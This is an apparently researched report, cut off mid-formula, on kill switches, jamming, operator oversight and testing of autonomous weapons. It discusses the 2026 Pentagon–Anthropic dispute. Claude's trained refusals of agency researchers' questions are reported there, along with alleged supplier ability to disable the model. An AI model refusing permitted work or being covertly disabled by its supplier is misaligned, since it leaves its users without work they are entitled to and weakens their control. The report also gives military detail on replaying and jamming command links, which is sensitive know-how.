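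- **Spare parts.** With few exceptions, no single failure may disable the system. Designers fit two sets of parts as far apart as possible, and each set has its own power source.
- **A strong signal.** The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times the power, from almost any direction.
- **Two commands.** The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it will act on a "terminate" command.
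- **Speed.** Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action.
- **No way back.** Termination must be irrevocable. The Army's drone switch, by contrast, has a "revive-all" setting that restores power, although a drone that has lost power in flight cannot recover.

A kill switch can fail even when the command arrives. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket went out of control. Aerospace America reported that the termination system fired all its detonators as expected, but the rocket did not break up immediately. The space news outlet Payload put the delay at 40 seconds. SpaceX had to improve the system and retest it before the next flight.

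An autonomous flight termination system uses an onboard computer to compare the vehicle's position and movement with limits that engineers load before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. It needs no radio link or human reaction, so jamming the command link cannot block it. On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, a fire cut communication between the upper stage's flight computers, and its engines shut down. The onboard system detected that the vehicle had broken a mission rule and destroyed it.

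The computer now makes a decision that a safety officer used to make, so the Range Commanders Council adds further conditions. Developers need specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system can replace the radio command. The system must have at least two independent sources of tracking data, because a false position could lead it to destroy a healthy rocket or let a stray one keep flying. Redundant computers must not share a software fault that could disable both, and the council suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working.

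A similar device could destroy a munition that left its permitted area, even under heavy jamming. But like any other boundary lock, it would only enforce rules loaded before launch, so it could not replace the person who notices the wedding party.

### Stopping on command or continuing on a heartbeat

A *stop-on-command* system runs until it receives a signal to stop, while a *heartbeat* system stops when it no longer receives a regular signal. The Army's kill switch is a stop-on-command system, even though it also sends heartbeats. The ground station constantly polls each drone's unit, and if a unit misses 15 cycles, or about 2.25 seconds, its light goes out. This warns the operator that the switch may not work, but the drone keeps flying. The designers chose this arrangement so that a flat battery or lost signal in the kill switch would not crash a healthy drone.

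The two designs fail in opposite ways under jamming. Suppose that jamming blocks the link on 30% of missions and that one mission in 50 needs a stop. Over 1,000 missions, the results would be:

| | Stop on command | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that need a stop | 20 | 20 |
| Missions that need a stop but continue | 6 | 0 |
| Missions that stop needlessly | 0 | 294 |

The stop-on-command system fails in 30% of the cases where someone needs it. The heartbeat system always stops when it loses contact, but jamming makes it abort 30% of all missions, nearly always needlessly. An army that had so many attacks aborted would be tempted to switch the heartbeat off.

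These figures rest on the assumption that jamming is equally likely whether or not a mission needs a stop. But an enemy jams most heavily around what it is defending, which is also where a munition chooses its target. The stop-on-command system could therefore fail on far more than 30% of the missions that need a stop.

Heartbeat systems can ignore short interruptions. If 30% of messages went missing at random, 15 in a row would be lost only about once in 70 million attempts. Jamming, however, blocks many consecutive messages for the same reason, which makes it another example of common-cause failure. Designers can allow for longer interruptions by making the system wait longer before it stops, but a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres without supervision during a 10-second wait.

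Some test ranges use a monitoring signal, called a heartbeat, as well as a stop command. If the receiver loses the heartbeat for longer than a set time, the vehicle destroys itself. The time limit depends on the vehicle's performance, since a fast missile can reach a town sooner than a slow drone. Engineers can also connect two receivers so that neither acts unless both have lost the signal, which prevents one faulty receiver from destroying a healthy vehicle. A needless stop on a range destroys a vehicle and wastes a day's work, but in battle it may also lead to the deaths of soldiers who were counting on the attack.

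### What a drone does without its operator

A system that loses its link needs a fallback, and designers usually choose from five:

| Lost-link behaviour | What it depends on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: circle and wait for the link to return | Navigation and enough fuel | The drone runs out of fuel over whatever is below. |
| Return to base | Navigation and a clear route | A false position sends it somewhere else. |
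| Land at once | A clear place to land | It lands on people, or an enemy captures it. |
| Self-destruct | A working charge or crash manoeuvre | A radio fault destroys a healthy drone, and debris falls on people. |
| Continue the mission | Navigation, and often target recognition | Nobody can call off an attack. |

The Range Commanders Council requires a remotely piloted aircraft without an autopilot to become unable to glide when it loses its control signal. The aircraft is meant to crash inside the area that the range has cleared of people, so the same rule would be dangerous over a city.

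In a NASA paper on uncrewed aircraft in American civil airspace, Fern et al. found that lost-link procedures varied considerably between aircraft and missions and followed no common standard. Crews also could not always rely on an aircraft to follow the procedure they had programmed. One of the paper's examples is the U.S. Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes.

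On 2 August 2010, operators at a naval air station in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes after take-off. It was programmed to return to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it veered north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. It had covered about 23 miles (37 kilometres) and was some 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, after about half an hour according to IEEE Spectrum. The military came close to sending fighters to intercept the aircraft.

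The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted how crews could fly the helicopter and changed the software. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that a user's action had contributed. The helicopter's fallback failed when the operators could not correct it. Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but ordinary flying gives little evidence about software that matters only when the link fails. Developers have to cut the link deliberately at many points in a flight to find such errors.

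Lost links were also common on this aircraft. In 2011 the Pentagon's test office found that the helicopter's main and backup data links would "drop out unexpectedly" even in ideal conditions, according to a news report republished by UAS Vision. None of the tests included jamming or other electronic warfare. On a ship deployment that year, the helicopter completed 29 of 58 assigned missions, though poor links were not the only reason.

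A last resort is to shoot the drone down, as the U.S. Air Force did to one of its own MQ-9 Reapers over Afghanistan in September 2009. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) compared that incident with the Fire Scout's flight. Shooting a drone down works for a large aircraft that takes hours to reach a border, but not for a small munition seconds from its target.

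### How jamming removes the abort

In Ukraine, small attack drones often lose their link to the operator near the end of the flight. As a drone descends, trees and buildings block the signal, and it gets closer to the jammers that protect its target. Many designers have responded by letting the drone finish the attack alone. Typically, the operator marks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it after the link fails.

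This equipment has moved beyond small trials. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The drones in Operation Spiderweb and, reportedly, Russia's V2U could also keep operating without a link. In 2025, the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, published an argument that drones will need a version of the commander's intent to continue useful missions after communications fail.

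A drone that cannot steer without its operator will usually miss if the link fails, so letting it finish the attack alone turns many misses into hits. However, the operator can no longer abort. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, nobody can stop it for about 17 seconds, long enough for a bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour to cover more than 200 metres. The risk is much greater with a munition that may search for 20 minutes without contact, because no human has examined the object it eventually attacks.

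Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that loses its link may keep operating within its set limits if its designers and commanders have allowed for that.

Armies can sometimes resist jamming without making drones autonomous or giving up the ability to abort an attack. Both sides in Ukraine now fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, so the operator keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones suit short attacks better than long searches.

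### What must happen before lost permissions return

Some weapons lose permissions in stages. A munition might lose permission to attack when its link or navigation fails, but still be allowed to fly, watch and wait. Designers then have to decide what should restore permission to attack.

Writing at the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli imagines a munition that has lost its data link and satellite navigation and has correctly stopped short of attacking. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link comes back for a few seconds. If the software reverses what it did when the signal failed, the munition could immediately regain full permission to attack, even though the target may have moved or the position update may be false.

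An enemy could exploit this with short pulses of jamming. As the signal hovers around a threshold, the weapon may repeatedly gain and lose permission to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Heating systems avoid similar behaviour by switching on and off at different temperatures. Oktenli proposes the same asymmetry for weapons, which would lose permission at once but regain it only after stronger evidence.

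In his scheme, developers would first list what must be true for each action, such as a working sensor, a confirmed position and an identified target. After a failure, permission to act would return only if the evidence stayed good for some time, agreed with an independent source or came with new approval from an operator. The restored permission would apply only to the evidence behind it, so a change of target or software version would cancel it. Testers would jam and deceive the weapon to see whether its permissions returned too early.

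Flight termination receivers can use a much looser rule. On newer models, one valid command resets the timer that would otherwise destroy the vehicle. That is reasonable on a range, because the restored link also lets a safety officer end the flight. But an armed munition might regain its link only during a brief gap in the jamming, too short for an operator to look at the target.

Stricter rules also make it easier to stop a weapon by jamming it. If a munition needs ten seconds of uninterrupted contact to attack, an enemy can block the attack by jamming for one second in every ten. Oktenli accepts that enemies will jam weapons to create safe areas for themselves, but he argues that attacking on poor evidence does not solve this. He would let the weapon keep scouting, and perhaps let it attack certain targets when several onboard sensors agree. Allowing those attacks brings back the risk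 of acting on poor evidence, because sensors that agree on a vehicle's shape may still miss civilians nearby.

Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. Oktenli thinks the amount should depend on the weapon, since a gun defending a base against many incoming drones can't wait as long as a munition near a village. Pentagon rules already require tests of AI-enabled weapons under electronic attack and in degraded states, but by his account they don't explicitly require testers to record how a weapon's permissions change over time. His proposal is sensible, but he offers no trial results showing how many lawful attacks it would prevent.

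### The switch as a target

A kill switch gives an enemy a new way to defeat a weapon, and an accident in California showed that triggering one might be easy. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, was flying normally from Edwards Air Force Base when it shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for what Time called a "death spiral". The $45 million aircraft crashed in the desert.

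The manufacturer told Norris that a team more than 250 kilometres away had been testing a termination signal, and that the Global Hawk was flying high enough to receive it. FlightGlobal reported that the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which belonged to a separate training area, and that the Air Force coordinated radio frequencies only within each area. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft received both the arm and the destruct commands. Requiring two commands gave no protection because the other team transmitted both.

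The receiver needed a way to check who had sent the commands, which *authentication* provides. Each command includes a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate, and the receiver ignores any command without a valid code. The Army's one-byte drone commands have no room for such a code, so any protection would have to come from the radios. That may be acceptable on a closed test range, but an enemy on a battlefield has a strong reason to search for a byte that works as a command.

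Authentication alone does not prevent *replay*, in which an enemy records a genuine command and retransmits it later. The usual remedy is to number the commands and have the receiver reject any number it has already accepted. The receiver must remember the last number after a power cut, or old commands will work again when it restarts.

An enemy could bring down a healthy stop-on-command drone by replaying a recorded stop signal. If the drone relies on heartbeats instead, recorded ones could keep it attacking after its operator has stopped sending them. Numbering the heartbeats doesn't fully solve this, because an enemy might block fresh ones before they arrive, store them and release them later. Each heartbeat therefore also needs an accurate time stamp, and the weapon has to reject old ones.

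An enemy may also capture a munition and extract its secret key. If the whole fleet shares that key, the enemy could use it to disable the rest. Developers can give each munition its own key, or use *digital signatures*, in which each munition carries a key that can check commands but not create them. The key that creates commands stays at headquarters, which becomes the most valuable target.

Attackers reached such a control centre in 2022. On 24 February, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they broke into the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service, and used legitimate management commands to disable tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. Authentication at the modem would not have helped much, because the commands came from the real control network.

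A kill-all switch for weapons carries the same risk. An army could require two people to approve a fleet-wide stop, or let each command disable only a few weapons. Both precautions would delay the stop when many drones really had malfunctioned, which is the situation the switch is meant for.

Authorised users can also trigger a kill switch by mistake. Aboard a ship in 2011, a Fire Scout operator's headset cord pressed the space bar on a keyboard. A software fault made the space bar act like the enter key, and a self-destruct countdown began. Fox News reported that the procedure needed several more steps to finish, and the helicopter survived. Encryption would not have prevented this, because the command came from an authorised keyboard. The extra confirmation steps helped, but they would also delay an operator who needed to stop an attack quickly.

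### Kill switches in exported weapons

A kill switch could also stop a weapon that has been captured or stolen. In June 2014, ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American-supplied vehicles, helicopters and tanks. It later used some of the captured equipment to seize the Mosul Dam. That November, in the Scientific American article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed building remote kill switches into such weapons. He noted that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple added a similar feature.

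Thieves could easily defeat a simple stop command by removing the weapon's antenna. Zittrain also suggested an expiry date, after which the weapon would stop working unless it had received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. This is a heartbeat with a very long interval, so a weapon without its antenna would expire. He argued that the necessary technology exists, since American nuclear weapons already have locks that require codes.

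A shorter renewal interval gives thieves less time to use the weapons, but it also gives less time to a lawful army whose satellite receivers are damaged or jammed. ISIS took the dam about two months after it captured Mosul. Weapons that needed renewal every 30 days would have expired before that attack, but with a six-month interval many would still have worked.

Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. If the buyer had held it, Iraq's government could have disabled the tanks it lost. If the supplier held it, the United States could enforce conditions on how customers used its weapons, but many buyers would go elsewhere. Disputes over suppliers' control of exported weapons already strain some alliances. The United Nations Security Council could also hold it, but any permanent member could veto its use.

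He raised several objections himself. The switch might fail when someone needed it, or an enemy might hack it and disable a friendly army. Tanks start without a key to avoid a similar problem, since soldiers in battle lose keys. Governments that trusted the switches might also export more weapons, and everyone would be worse off if thieves could easily bypass the switches.

How easily someone could remove a kill switch depends on the weapon. A switch built into a missile's guidance computer would be hard to remove without ruining the missile, but a mechanic might replace the electronics that block a truck's engine. Remote locking has worked on stolen civilian machinery. In 2022, Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, and when some of it reached Chechnya, the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. They could still sell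 it for parts or look for someone who could unlock it.

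## Who holds the switch, and whether a person uses it in time

A kill switch works only if someone notices that something is wrong, has the authority to stop the system, and uses the switch before the system does harm. Air-defence crews normally have that authority because they operate the weapon themselves, but American crews still shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

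The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can wait for its crew to approve each launch or fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

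The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several causes combined. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not to identify false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poorer picture of the airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile.

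On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, the battery kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had removed the standby interlock without realising that nothing else would stop the missiles from firing.

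The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between air-defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

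With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a large share of the warnings will be false even if the software is very accurate. If it mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the warnings would be wrong. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, but a crew facing a real volley of missiles may not have time to use it.

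### Accepting the machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crews' training encouraged this bias, but people without that training also show it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much AI advice sways people in simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and choose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer, though its responses were in fact random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy fell from about 70% for their first answers to about 50% for their final ones, so they would have done better without the advice. The participants were civilians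 judging pictures on a screen, and the memory task was deliberately hard, so trained crews might be less easily swayed.

Training doesn't remove the effect, though. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest, although they were free to ignore the advice and had the training to recognise the errors.

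People also accept more errors when objecting takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 participants review an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. An operator who must explain every abort in writing, but not approvals, has a similar incentive to approve.

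Bias can also lead people to trust a machine too little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with slightly more relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew the technology well. This is some reason to choose experienced operators, but armies that buy autonomous weapons often hope to need fewer operators.

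These experiments show that a person's presence is weak evidence that the AI's labels are being independently checked. If an operator sees only the AI's label and a blurred image, and nearly always agrees with the label, the operator and the AI will mostly be wrong in the same cases. None of the experiments measures how often a drone operator would miss a real civilian.

### How many systems one person can watch

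Even an unbiased operator can look at only so many screens. If every system needs a regular check, the upper limit is:

**N = T / c**

- *N* is the number of systems one operator can supervise.
- *T* is the time within which each system needs a check.
- *c* is how long a check takes.

If each drone needs a 10-second check every minute, one operator can supervise 60 / 10 = 6 drones. This leaves no time to answer a radio call, look twice at an unclear picture or rest. An operator who keeps a third of each minute free can supervise four.

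An operator who checks six drones in turn, for 10 seconds each, leaves each one unobserved for 50 seconds of every minute. At 30 metres per second, a drone flies 1.5 kilometres in that time. With 20 drones, a full round of checks takes 200 seconds, and each drone flies 5.7 kilometres between checks.

The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong. If one of six drones behaves oddly and the operator spends a minute working out why, the other five each miss a check, and some go 110 seconds without one. If jamming disturbs several drones at once, the operator falls behind just when checks matter most, much as Waymo's remote workers did during the power cut in San Francisco.

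Designers can reduce the operator's workload by having each drone send an alert only when it detects a problem, such as a low battery or a weak signal. But if the software calculates a 98% probability that a tractor is a tank, it would not send an alert, so the operator would have to check the target unprompted to catch the mistake.

### When the AI starts and a person watches

Workload matters more if the weapon doesn't wait for approval, as in the future systems described in the American targeting doctrine of April 2026. Bloomberg News reported that AI is also meant to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time between detecting a target and attacking it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

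When the AI starts an attack, a slow or distracted operator loses the chance to stop it. Take the operator who checks six drones in turn for 10 seconds each. One of the drones starts an attack at a random moment, without an alarm, and the operator needs one full check to discover the mistake and abort. The chance of finishing that check in time depends on how long the attack can still be stopped:

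| Time from the start of the attack to the last moment for an abort | Chance that the operator completes a check in time |
|---|---|
| 70 seconds or more | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 83% |
| 40 seconds | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 17% |
| 10 seconds or less | 0% |

Reducing the time from 60 seconds to 20 makes the attack three times as fast but cuts the chance of a timely check to a fifth. These figures are optimistic because they assume the operator recognises every mistake and the stop command arrives at once.

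An alarm at the start of each attack would help a great deal if the drones attacked one at a time, because the operator could turn to the right drone immediately. If all six attacked together, the operator would need a minute to check them all. It would be better for each drone to wait until the operator had checked the one before. That would restore the time to abort, but it would give up much of the speed for which the army wanted AI.

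The doctrine itself says commanders must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also acknowledges a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

More automation can sometimes give people better information for a decision. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg News that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review. Such a check might have drawn attention to the Iranian girls' school before the strike. It could run hours before an attack, while people still have time to consider what it finds.

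### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Someone who notices a failure in time may still lack the authority to stop the system. In an army, authority follows the chain of command. A legal dispute in 2026 concerned whether an AI supplier had, or wanted, some of that authority.

Anthropic, an American company, develops the general-purpose language model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop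 using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and later issued formal designations under two laws.

The government argued that the restrictions amounted to an "operational veto". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. At a hearing in March, a government lawyer said the company might also tamper with future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

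Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) responds to the government's fears by stating that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once Claude is running on a classified government network. According to the brief, Anthropic's staff cannot log in, see how the military uses the model or push changes to it. The model stays the same until the government installs a complete replacement, which it can test first. Anthropic also said it had offered contract language giving up any operational veto, and argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms without complaint.

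Two courts reached different results, partly because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access, and that nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked it. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic was not one. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing beforehand.

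On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority ruled that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the risk could exist even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

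Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Lin had given similar evidence less weight. The refusals she examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve them. She also noted that it was undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to Claude's use in an operation an Anthropic executive had asked about.

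On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks one designation, and the other remains in force.

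Much of the argument turned on the word "veto", which can refer to several kinds of control:

| Supplier's control | When it takes effect | Its place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shut-off | At any moment during use | Anthropic denied having one, and Lin found no explanation in the government's record of how one could work. |
| Refusals trained into the model | During use, but fixed before delivery | The appeals court treated them as a supply-chain risk. |
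| Contract terms | When the customer complies or a court enforces them | Anthropic insisted on two prohibitions but had no technical means of enforcing them. |
| Replacement models | When the government installs a new version | The government feared tampering, though it tests each version before use. |

Unlike a remote shut-off, a trained refusal is not a kill switch. It can still stop a task, and it needs no radio link, but nobody decides at the time whether stopping is wise. The model will refuse just as firmly when it has misunderstood a harmless request. Testing can reveal some of these mistakes before an operation, whereas the customer would get no such warning of a remote shut-off.

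### Should a supplier be able to stop a weapon?

The White House addressed this in June, while both cases were under way, in *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum also known as NSPM-11. The memorandum ordered the revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It also instructs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

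NSPM-11 lets the armed forces hold a kill switch themselves, because it requires military AI to be "controllable", which includes the ability to take corrective action. It is less clear about how agencies should prevent suppliers from having one. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means", but a clause can only forbid a company to use a hidden shut-off, and finding one requires technical inspection. The memorandum is also unclear about trained refusals, which might block a use the military wants even though the government knew about them when it accepted the model.

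The best argument for giving a supplier a switch is that the supplier is outside the chain of command. Interlocks and operators offer little protection if a commander deliberately orders an attack on civilians, because the commander can have the interlocks reset and replace an operator who refuses. The chain of command is therefore a common cause that can disable several safeguards at once. A supplier may also learn of a dangerous defect from other customers and be able to stop every affected system before the army has traced the problem.

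But a supplier's switch is a new point of failure that the army doesn't control. An intruder could seize it, as attackers did with the KA-SAT network, or a foreign government could pressure the staff who operate it. The company could go bankrupt or make an honest mistake about a lawful operation. If its switch disabled an air-defence system during an attack, soldiers and the civilians behind them might die, and the people responsible would answer to shareholders instead of a military court or an elected government.

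A supplier would also struggle to use its switch well. To recognise misuse, it would need a live view of classified operations, and that access would be a valuable target for spies. Even with that view, it could rarely act in time, because a munition's final approach may be over before anyone can reach the company's duty officer. A supplier's switch is therefore much harder to justify for a munition in flight than for software that helps staff plan attacks over hours or days.

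Armies could get some of the same independence by giving a second switch to a government body outside the unit that carries out the attack, such as a separate command with its own legal advisers. This would keep companies out of military decisions, and an attack that should be stopped would still go ahead only if both groups failed to stop it. It would protect less against an unlawful order from the top, since both groups ultimately answer to the same political leaders.

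Suppliers have more influence before delivery, when they can refuse to sell a system for a use they consider unsafe. Refusing requires no link to the battlefield and leaves the army free to run what it has bought, but it works only if the buyer has no good alternative. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that in February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

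## Simulation and testing before deployment

A person watching a weapon may notice a failure too late to intervene, so developers try to find failures before the weapon enters service. Much of this work happens in simulation, where developers can run a scenario many times and a munition that attacks a tractor by mistake hurts no one. Finding failures is easier than estimating how often the remaining ones will occur, because the estimate depends on how closely the simulation matches the battlefield.

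### The steps of a campaign

Nobody can test an AI-enabled weapon in every situation. If ten factors, such as the weather and the type of vehicle, can each take five values, they combine in almost ten million ways. Testers also can't assume that similar situations will give similar results. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why traditional comprehensive testing no longer works. Developers therefore test a sample of situations, usually in this order:

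1. **Define the operating conditions.** Developers specify where, when and against what the weapon will operate, such as armoured vehicles on open farmland in daylight. The results apply only within those conditions, so a munition with a perfect record over farmland has no record over a town.
2. **Build scenarios.** Engineers draw on recorded missions, accident reports and the unsafe commands that STPA identified. Software then varies details such as the lighting, the position of each vehicle and the faults in each sensor.
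3. **Run them.** If the simulation runs 100 times faster than real time, a 20-minute flight takes 12 seconds, and 1,000 computers can complete 7.2 million flights a day. Some decision software behaves realistically only at normal speed, which would reduce the total to 72,000.
4. **Search for failures.** Algorithms steer the simulation towards situations in which the weapon is likely to go wrong.
5. **Fix the failures and rerun the scenarios.** Engineers repeat the old scenarios because retraining a model to recognise tractors may make it worse at recognising buses. They also need new ones, in case the model has learned only the cases in the test.
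6. **Add real hardware.** Engineers connect the weapon's own computer and sensors to the simulated world, which can expose electrical faults and delays, such as the one before the rotors stopped in the Army's kill switch test.
7. **Test on a range.** The complete weapon flies with an inert warhead against dummy targets. Engineers compare the results with the simulation's predictions and correct the simulation where they differ.

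For the third step, the Pentagon's AI guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software on its intended processors, because any substitute could miss important failures. The government must therefore buy the rights to use that software in its own simulator. A second Pentagon guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), recommends government-owned simulators so that the results don't depend on the developer's goals. It warns that limited access to a supplier's software can prevent this, so a buyer may have to negotiate access in the contract.

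The cause of a failure can be as hard to find as the failure itself. If a munition attacks a tractor, the fault may lie in the code, the training data or a dirty lens. The autonomy guidebook suggests recording what the software perceived and how it reached its decision, which it calls *cognitive instrumentation*, but cautions that these records may not explain a neural network's output.

### Searching for rare failures

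Testing with random scenarios is an inefficient way to find rare failures, because most runs end without one. *Adaptive stress testing* uses an algorithm to search for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to examine ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision.

The algorithm controls whatever the system under test cannot, such as the wind, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. For a loitering munition, it would work as follows:

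1. At each moment of a simulated flight, the algorithm chooses a small disturbance, such as a gust or a blurred camera image.
2. The simulator calculates what the munition does next.
3. When the flight ends, the algorithm receives a high score if the munition attacked a tractor. It loses points for each disturbance according to how unlikely that disturbance is, and for how far the flight was from a failure.
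4. Over many flights, it learns which sequences of disturbances cause an attack on a tractor while remaining as ordinary as possible.

Suppose one kind of sensor glitch always causes a wrong attack but happens only once in a million flights. Five blurred images in a row also cause a wrong attack, and each image has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being blurred. The five blurred images have a probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times that of the glitch, so they get the better score. A human tester might have concentrated on the glitch because it is more dramatic.

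This shows engineers what to fix first, but it does not give the overall failure rate, because other routes to failure may exist. The algorithm may also miss a failure that depends on something it cannot vary. If it can change the weather but not the shape of a tractor's loader, it will never find a failure caused by a raised loader.

*Importance sampling* can estimate the rate of a rare failure once engineers know which conditions produce it. They simulate those conditions much more often than they occur in reality, then correct for the exaggeration:

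**failure rate ≈ (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N) / N**

- *N* is the number of simulated flights.
- *f* is 1 for a flight that ends in a failure and 0 for any other flight.
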